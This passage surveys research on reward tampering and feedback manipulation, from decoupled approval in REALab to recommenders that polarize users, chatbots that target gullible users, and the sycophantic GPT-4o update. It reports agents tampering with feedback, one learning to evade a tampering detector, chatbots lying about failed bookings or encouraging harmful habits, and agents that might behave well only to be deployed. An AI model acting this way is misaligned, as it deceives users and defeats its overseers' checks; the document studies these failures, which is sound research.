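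A corruption function resembles the likelihood that a direct learner needs, since both relate what people want to what they say. But a direct learner relies on one likelihood, while Uesato and colleagues look for algorithms that work for a class of corruption functions without knowing which one applies.

No algorithm could work for all of them. If $c$ replaced every rating with 5, the ratings would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that

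$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

The amount added, $c_{s'}$, can depend on what the agent has just done, but it must be the same for every query.

### Useful work and a button

In this method, each query is an action, and the person rates it with its long-term consequences in mind. The agent can then prefer the action with the highest expected rating, without adding up later ratings. As in *MONA*, ignoring later ratings rules out tampering that takes several steps to work, but not tampering that a single action can achieve.

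If the agent proposes each action and waits for the rating before acting, the action can't corrupt its own rating. But the person then has to answer before every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out the first and submits the second for rating.

The smallest example in the paper has two actions, which we can call useful work and pressing a button. Work deserves a rating of 1. Pressing the button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating that follows. Ordinary approval training always rates the action just taken, so work gets 1, pressing the button gets 0 + 10 = 10, and the agent learns to press the button.

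Now let the agent press the button with probability $p$ and choose its queries independently. The presses add $10p$ to the average rating of *every* query:

$$\text{work: } 1 + 10p, \qquad \text{button: } 10p.$$

On average, work scores 1 higher than pressing the button, however often the agent presses it. The averages are 6 for work and 5 for pressing if the agent presses half of the time, and 10 and 9 if it presses 90% of the time.

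The advantage is small compared with the noise. When the agent presses half the time, each rating is 5 above or below its average, and it takes about 200 ratings of each action to tell averages of 6 and 5 apart with reasonable confidence. Human ratings are expensive, and these are harder to give than usual because the person has to imagine the results of an action the agent may not have taken.

### Why the corruption cancels out

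Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly. After each rating, the decoupled version makes the change

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and the gradient points in the direction that makes the query $k$ more likely. A higher rating gives a stronger push in that direction. Under the assumption about corruption, and leaving out $\alpha$, the expected change is

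$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The corruption separates out because it depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries add up to 1:

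$$\sum_k \pi(k \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s) = \nabla \sum_k \pi(k \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

This leaves only the first term, the expected change under true ratings. In ordinary approval training, the rated action is also the one taken, so $c_{s'}$ and $k$ vary together and the separation fails.

### Feedback made of blocks

In most simulated environments, the reward reaches the learning algorithm through a channel that no action can affect. Kumar and colleagues built REALab at DeepMind to remove that protection. A *register* in REALab stores a number as the distance between two blocks in the agent's 3D world. The agent can change the next reading by pushing one block, or that reading and all later ones by pushing the other. It can therefore tamper with feedback through the ordinary physics of the world, without the designers adding a special tile for it.

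In Uesato and colleagues' main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the register's reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

A neural network trained on the true rewards simulated the human rater. It did not penalize tampering, much like a person who doesn't notice it.

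| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

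The standard agent pursued the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% tampering rate shows roughly how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval, even without decoupling. Agents trained this way stopped seeking out the blocks, but they still grabbed one when collecting apples brought them close to it. Decoupling removed about two-thirds of the remaining tampering for policy gradients and about half for Q-learning.

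The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues also randomly generated 1,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the rater's return. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all 1,000 environments, while ordinary approval training succeeded in 35%. In a second 3D task, every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The rater in that task had learned to penalize tampering, so the task provides little evidence about decoupling.

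This is early evidence from 2020. The 3D results average two training runs per agent, and the approval agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. The experiments used no human ratings.

### Later work on short-sighted approval

*MONA* keeps the short-sighted approval and drops the decoupling. One of its experiments uses a small grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera only leads to reward later, so a fully short-sighted agent doesn't learn to do it. That agent would still press the button in the earlier example, because pressing it is rewarded immediately, and decoupling addresses this kind of tampering.

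Approval must also reflect what the overseer *expects* an action to lead to. When approval in the MONA experiments instead depended on what a frozen copy of a model went on to do, the trained model learned to exploit that copy, and the reward hacking returned.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released data from neural-network agents in the camera task. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had a hacking rate of 91.5% by the end of training. Those trained using MONA with perfect approval had a hacking rate of 0% and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict intended and hacking behavior. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original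 experiment, so it may have learned too little to hack or to do the task.

### Persuasion raises one rating

The proof does not apply if an action can raise its own rating without changing the ratings of other actions. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

Suppose that pressing the button briefly convinces the person that pressing it is an excellent idea but doesn't change their other ratings. A query about the button then gets 10 if the agent has just pressed it and 0 otherwise, while a query about work always gets 1. If the agent presses the button with probability $p$, the button's average rating is $10p$. Decoupled training therefore favors the button once $p$ exceeds 10%, and the gap widens as $p$ increases.

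Decoupling still helps if the agent rarely presses the button at first, because ordinary approval training would favor pressing it at any $p$. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may avoid tampering for this reason even when their assumption fails, as it does in REALab.

Real persuasion usually lasts longer than one step. If one press kept the person convinced for ten steps, and the agent couldn't tell whether the person was still convinced, the threshold would drop from 10% to about 1%.

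The fool in the three-state game can have the same effect. Let the expert rate the agent's queries, except that the fool rates them when the agent has just gone to the fool. The user wants diamonds, so the expert gives 0.25 to a search and 0 to everything else. The fool gives 1 to collecting a rock, 1 to another visit and 0 to the rest. If the agent visits the fool with probability $p$, the average ratings are

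$$\text{search: } 0.25(1-p), \qquad \text{rock: } p, \qquad \text{visit the fool: } p.$$

Searching has the highest rating only while $p$ is below 20%. An agent that starts by choosing among its four actions at random visits the fool 25% of the time, so training pushes it toward rocks and further visits. If it instead starts by visiting the fool 10% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other three actions, training pushes it toward diamonds. Under ordinary approval training, both agents learn to visit the fool, because the fool always rates the visit itself and gives it 1.

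The REALab experiments can't show how well decoupled approval works against lasting persuasion of this kind. Moving a block can shift all later readings by the same amount or alter the current reading, but it can't permanently raise the rating of one particular action.

### The same feedback can produce a different agent

Uesato and colleagues' decoupled version of Q-learning estimates each action's approval and includes a correction term. Without that term, the algorithm can learn from the same feedback to press the original button, which adds 10 to every rating.

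This happens because the policy changes during training. Suppose the agent chooses the button 90% of the time during half of its training and 10% of the time during the other half, for both its actions and its queries.

| Query | Rating in the button phase | Rating in the work phase | Average over all its queries | Average with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Button | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

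Work is ahead of the button by 1 in each phase but far behind overall, because most queries about the button come from the phase when presses inflate nearly every rating. The correction gives more weight to queries that were unlikely when the agent made them, so both phases count equally for both actions.

Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the agent preferred work on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without it and none with ordinary approval Q-learning.

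This is a problem for incentive analysis because both versions would have the same causal influence diagram, with no arrow from the choice of query to the corruption. The diagram assumes that the agent maximizes a stated objective, and the uncorrected algorithm doesn't maximize the one its designers intended. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyze the learning process itself, asking whether each expected update raises true approval and which policy the agent eventually approaches.

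### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Alex Turner made a broader objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those computations may have nothing to do with reward, so a trained agent need not want reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

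In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an AI for putting trash in a can. The AI later works out that the button causes the reward. But training has strengthened its habits of finding and picking up trash, and these give it no reason to press the button. If it understands that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead of trash, it even has a reason not to press it.

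One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about fitness. Training also selects equally for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, the selected agent might want reward, the goal or red things.

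Proofs that an algorithm converges to the highest reward don't settle the question either, because they usually require the agent to try everything, and real agents don't explore that thoroughly. Turner compares this requirement to a learning rule that would force someone to travel across the world for drugs because the drugs would be extremely rewarding.

REALab supports the point about exploration. Kumar and colleagues found that agents didn't learn about tampering if the registers were too far from the apples, so the researchers had to place the registers closer. But when tampering is easy to find, ordinary training does reinforce it. In the two-action example, policy gradients without decoupling, the kind of algorithm Turner's essay is about, trained the agent to prefer the button.

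Turner's trash collector also offers limited reassurance. It leaves the button alone because it wants to keep its present goal, as a TI-considering agent does. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse. An agent that had come to value rocks for their own sake would avoid the expert for the same reason, whether or not it cared about reward.

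### What an incentive can still predict

Incentive analysis can avoid much of this objection if it describes what training reinforces, without claiming that the agent thinks about reward. When a visit to the fool leads to higher ratings, training makes the visit more likely whatever the agent is thinking. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the process that shapes an agent and the agent's pursuit of its aims. The two are separate once training ends, but they happen together in an agent that keeps learning, as agents do in online reward modeling.

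*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's main claims but adds that the developers of these systems want agents that score well. If an agent misses a source of reward because it explores too little, developers have a reason to improve its exploration, which also makes it more likely to find ways to tamper.

The other main reply concerns more capable agents, which Kumar and colleagues expect to find ways of tampering more easily and to recognize more readily that tampering would raise the observed feedback. Agents that choose among high-level actions may also need less exploration, because a single instruction to a lower-level controller can start a long sequence of steps that ends in tampering. An agent that plans by using a model to predict its reward, like the ones Cohen and colleagues describe, can choose tampering without first having done it by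 accident. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods that learn without such a model.

Language models complicate Turner's account because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. The 2022 essay left this case open, and Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly for this reason.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that training might favor a reward-seeker because reward is a single, simple goal that works in every task. The essay calls this far from certain but reports signs of something similar in some current models. It extends the argument to agents that want whatever reinforces their latest action, and to agents that want developers to deploy them. An agent that wants to be deployed might give up reward now to keep its influence later, so it could behave well throughout training.

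Redwood Research also proposes a test for reward-seekers. Developers would offer a model real control over its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer is real. But it may suspect a trick, and training models to pass the test may teach them to disbelieve the offer.

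Suppose an agent wants high ratings and acts on that desire by pressing a button that inflates all of them. Decoupled approval should weaken the desire, because pressing the button still gets a lower average rating than working. It offers less protection against an agent that wants something other than ratings. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) found that models inflated their grades of their own work less when those grades didn't affect their reward. They warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it.

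## Systems trained on the reactions of their users

Most of the raters in the experiments so far were programs whose standards never changed. Developers train news feeds and chatbots on the clicks and ratings of users, who can change their minds. A system can therefore get more approval by changing its users' preferences, although a rise in approval may only mean that it now matches their existing preferences better.

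### A recommender that learns to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that use reinforcement learning to collect as many clicks as possible over a series of recommendations. Such a system usually records only what users do. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but an article about federal politics will probably get a click only from the first. The causal influence diagram therefore needs a hidden node for the user's interests, $\theta^T$. Recommendations can change these interests, which gives the path

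$$A_1 \to \theta^T_2 \to S_3 \to R,$$

where $S_3$ is the updated record of clicks. As in the recommender that showed panda posts, the system can gain by changing what people want to click on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. A system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend under the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

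In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the others. When users with a political leaning see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies that found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

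A recommender that shows the strong left user only left-wing articles expects 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose it instead shows $k$ right-wing articles, which bring the user to the 75% limit, and then left-wing articles for the rest of the episode. It expects

$$0.1k + 0.75(30-k)$$

clicks, which is more than 12 for any $k$ up to 16. The recommender could therefore spend more than half of the episode on articles the user dislikes and still come out ahead.

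The researchers used ordinary Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, which a neural network might have missed. The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode identifying which way the user leaned. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side until about the halfway point, and articles from the user's own side after that. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because it could not polarize them. The same three phases appeared with users it was not trained on.

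A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for ten steps and then stayed with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. Training still led to the polarizing policy every time the researchers repeated it. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists. It provides no evidence about how strongly real articles polarize real readers, because the researchers wrote the rule for that effect themselves.

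### Why the earlier remedies do not carry over directly

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is not tampering with a reward function. Polarizing a user changes how the environment responds to a recommendation, but the reward for a click stays the same.

Most of the remedies assume that the hidden quantity the agent learns about carries no information about what will happen next. A user's interests carry a lot, since they determine the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that TI-considering agents, direct learning and counterfactual reward don't transfer to recommenders. They consider the TI-ignoring approach more promising. Like the redesigned recommender, it would reward the clicks that a model of the user's interests predicts. But the model would have to include, for example, an interest in politics that the user developed independently, while leaving out interests that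 the recommender created. Path-specific objectives can treat interests as a delicate state, but using them also requires knowing how interests would have developed without the recommender's influence, and this isn't known.

Companies have plenty of data for building models of users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts whether a user will like, share, favorite or dislike an item, given the user's last 150 interactions. The data come from 636 million events involving 2.5 million users of a platform. If earlier recommendations changed those users' tastes, a good simulator will learn that effect. Developers could use the simulator to estimate and remove the effect, but a recommender that only maximizes simulated engagement could learn to exploit it.

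### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

A chatbot can tailor what it says to each user much more finely than a system that chooses among three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training method, KTO, makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, which the simulated users rated. The model had already had safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all of the tests.

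Language models also played the users. In the table, the last column classifies the main way in which the chatbot raised its ratings.

| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned | Source of the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit the user wanted to continue | To encourage violence, theft or drug use | An existing wish |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views | An existing opinion |
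| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | Missing information or a changed plan |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it | A changed choice |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. Only the advice setting and the booking cases where the chatbot discouraged the trip clearly involve steering the user's actions to get better ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users always enjoyed the harmful action and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly.

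It is also unrealistic for every therapy user to reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, and had the others reward good advice. The background information for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target gameable users when the researchers replaced the hints about gullibility with other differences between the groups.

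A simple calculation shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. A chatbot that can't tell the groups apart gains from harmful answers only if

$$0.02g > 0.98l,$$

so $g$ must be more than 49 times as large as $l$. A chatbot that can tell them apart gains $0.02g$ on average and loses nothing. The share of gameable users then affects how quickly it learns to target them, but not whether doing so pays. It also limits how visible the change is. If every gameable user went from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by only two percentage points.

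### Safeguards that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to each round of training. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when this data made up 75% of the total, but its scores on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity improved. Without the safety data, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. The tests didn't include the kind of user the chatbot had learned to target.

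As another safeguard, the researchers used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that trained the chatbot against the rejected answers. These filters often reduced harm, but none was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings but led it to discourage users from traveling instead. This is arguably worse as feedback tampering, because users discover a false confirmation when they try to travel but have nothing to complain about if they have dropped the plan.

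A judge could easily recognize the harmful conversations in the therapy and political settings, but had more difficulty in the other two. The chatbots' written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning of harm. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to reason before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and caution that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

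The same training also made larger models harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. Training conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts to train on up to ten were too unstable to show whether longer conversations would lead to more manipulation. The main weakness is the lack of human users. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. A paid evaluator is usually harder to target than a user because the model has no information about that person.

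### Rewriting the reward program is rarer

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether models that learn to be sycophantic go on to tamper with their own reward, including by editing the code that computes it. They had to design a careful sequence of training tasks, and even then the models tampered only very rarely. Williams and colleagues contrast this with their own results, in which harmful behavior emerged from ordinary training on exploitable ratings.

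Exploration probably explains much of the difference. A slightly more flattering answer is close to what a chatbot already says, and it can get a slightly better rating immediately. Training can then reinforce the flattery, and the process can repeat. Editing a reward program usually brings no reward until the agent has completed several unusual steps. The agents in REALab had a similar difficulty when the blocks that stored their feedback were too far away. More capable agents may find long sequences of steps more easily, so code editing won't necessarily remain as rare as it was in 2024.

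### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company believes the user ratings probably made the shift worse because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user contributed to the problem. OpenAI didn't publish an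 experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before the release depended partly on the same kind of approval. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. A trial that measures approval can't show whether a model has learned to win it in the wrong way. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials go well.

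The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This could mean that the harm from flattery appeared later while users' taste for it stayed the same, or that ChatGPT changed what users wanted.

The formal definition of an incentive suggests how to test whether a flattering answer gained its rating partly by changing the user. The test would keep the answer the same but give the user the attitudes that a more balanced conversation would have produced. If the rating fell, the change in the user contributed to it, whereas a rating that stayed high would mean the answer exploited an existing taste. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The case is good evidence that training on users' ratings can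 reward the wrong behavior, but it doesn't establish that the model gained its ratings by changing users.

### What experiments with people have found

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether flattery changes people. The study first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. In conflicts where a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

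The researchers then ran two randomized experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a conflict and imagined receiving either a sycophantic or a more critical answer. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference sycophancy made on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' judgment | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
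|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The same answers changed people's judgments of the conflict, but a tampering incentive would require this change to have caused the better ratings, and the experiments don't show that it did. People may give better ratings because they enjoy hearing that they are right, and become more convinced of it only as a side effect. To test this, researchers would have to vary people's judgments of the conflict separately from the answers they rate.

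Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

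In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The share of conversations with these risks also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues note that the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so replacing user ratings with that kind of model wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

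Most of these findings concern potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed before the conversation or did afterwards. But some transcripts did show that users had sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it, saying the words weren't their own. A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would have recorded only their approval.

As of late 2026, there is experimental evidence that agreeable chatbots influence people and that people rate them more highly, and evidence from simulations that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation. None of these studies shows a deployed chatbot that learned to change its users *because* the change improved its ratings.

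### When the intended reward itself can change

So far, a better measurement could in principle settle whether a system served what the user wanted. That assumes there is one answer. In the earlier diagrams, $\Theta_*$ stood for the intended reward and no action could alter it. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. They define a *dynamic reward Markov decision process* as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

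$\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the possible states and actions, as before. $\Theta$ is now the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of the next world state $s'$ and the next cognitive state $\theta'$, so an action can change both.

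A person in one cognitive state can judge what should happen to them in another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if the person would not judge the same policy best in every cognitive state they could reach. The designer then has to decide which of these judgments count.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy for the next step. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. While energized, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by how she feels at the time, constant nudging over five steps totals −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, while leaving her alone totals 5 × 10 = 50.

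The designer still has to choose between Diana's two selves even after making her mood part of the state and using a single reward function that depends on it. That function has to score a nudge given to a tired person. Scoring it by her present mood gives the calculation above, and scoring it any other way is a different choice between the two selves.

### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Diana, who starts out tired, over five steps. It also shows what Derek's AI assistant should do under each objective. The assistant can motivate Derek to write. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

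| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Always nudge Diana | Never nudge Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at that step | 300 | 50 | Leave alone |
| Final | Those held at the end | 500 | 50 | Push until the last step |
| Initial | Those held at the start | −500 | 50 | Push |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | −500 | 50 | Push |
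| Constrained real-time | Those held at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Ruled out | 50 | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Those held now, for the next step only | −100 | 10 | Push |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects | 500 or −500 | −500 or 50 | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with doing nothing | Ruled out | Allowed | Leave alone |

ParetoUD allows only policies that every possible self considers at least as good as having no system. Among those, it selects a policy for which no allowed alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. For Diana, this means never nudging, because her tired self objects to every nudge.

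Several of these objectives resemble existing methods. Scoring a recommender by its total clicks resembles the real-time objective, and scoring a chatbot by the rating a user gives after reading its answer resembles the final one. Current-reward-function optimization resembles the initial objective. Counterfactual reward and path-specific objectives resemble the natural-shifts objective when their baseline is to do nothing.

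Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, the user at risk of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Real-time and final reward favor converting him, and the general rules that protect him also leave Diana on the couch. Only the privileged objective can treat the two differently, because the designer decides in each case which version of the user to trust.

Derek's case is a problem for initial and natural-shift reward. No one has tampered with his ambition, and he would have had it without the system. Acting on it makes him someone who dislikes his life, yet under both objectives the system should push him toward it. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence in some case or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

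Defenders of real-time reward can reply that if Bob's ratings are right, he really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This reply assumes that Bob reports his feelings on the same scale before and after his conversion, but he has a reason to exaggerate both times. Over five steps, the original Bob could prevent the change by rating the first conspiracy video below −350 instead of at −100. The converted Bob could then reverse the result by raising his own ratings, and the original Bob could respond with a still lower rating.

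### Looking a shorter or longer way ahead

Short-sighted training, which removed much of the tampering in REALab, helps with Bob but doesn't resolve this problem. Real-time reward favors converting him only if the system looks at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and converting him earns 0. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that in a class of problems with two possible reward functions, a system that looks far enough ahead will have an incentive to influence the person if doing so leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

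But a short horizon can also lead a system to influence users badly. Clickbait gets more engagement today but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click shows it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

This case also exposes a weakness in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, which identifies when a recommender is responding to its influence on users but not whether that influence is bad. If recommendations had no effect on users, a click-maximizing recommender would show clickbait, because nobody would lose trust. The far-sighted recommender shows something else to keep its users' trust, so by their definition it is exploiting user tampering.

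### When the fool changes the user's mind

The ten-state game can illustrate how changing preferences affect the earlier remedies. The user starts out wanting diamonds, and each search succeeds 25% of the time. Suppose one visit to the fool now persuades the user to sincerely want rocks for the rest of the episode, instead of producing a false answer. Nine searches yield 2.25 diamonds on average. One visit followed by collecting eight rocks scores 8 under the user's new preferences and 0 under the original ones.

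A direct learner with a perfect likelihood was safe from the old fool because it knew that his answers were uninformative. Now the user's answer of "rock" truthfully reports what the user wants. If the agent is supposed to serve what the user wants at each step, the path $A_1 \to \Theta_{*,2} \to R_2$ runs through the intended reward, and the agent goes to the fool. If it is supposed to serve the user's original wishes, it looks for diamonds, but it must also ignore a sincere change of mind that it did not cause.

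A TI-ignoring agent that starts with "diamond" has no reason to visit the fool, but it will switch to rocks if someone else persuades the user to prefer them. A counterfactual agent whose safe policy avoids the fool keeps looking for diamonds, unless the user would have met the fool anyway. Both seem to behave well, but neither would have a reason to take the user to a good teacher.

### The best reply for fixed and counterfactual objectives

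Defenders of these objectives need only claim that a system shouldn't gain by changing people to suit its objective. They don't have to claim that a person's initial or natural preferences are the right ones. Ward and colleagues discuss a definition of manipulation as influence that is covert and intentional. By that definition, an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't manipulate its users even if it changes them.

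This answers part of the objection from Derek. The assistant pushes him to write because he wants to be a poet, and it would gain nothing by giving him an ambition that was easier to satisfy. As a current-reward-function optimizer, it can also update and stop pushing once Derek says he hates the life. Carroll and colleagues point out that such updates won't help someone like Bob, who will ask for more conspiracy videos once he believes them. A counterfactual baseline of doing nothing would still protect him.

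The drawback is that the objective gives the system no credit for improving anyone's preferences. This seems minor for a music recommender, given that it removes the incentive to manipulate. It matters much more for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is partly to change people. Designers could choose a different baseline for each application and decide openly which kinds of influence to allow. Carroll and colleagues accept that this works in simple settings, but they doubt that anyone could write one objective that produces acceptable behavior in every situation a general assistant might meet. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

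The reply also depends on users being hard to change by accident, which is the stability condition for path-specific objectives. Cheng and colleagues' results make that doubtful for chatbots. Eight rounds of conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more stubborn in their conflicts, even though nobody had trained it to do this and it gained nothing from doing so.
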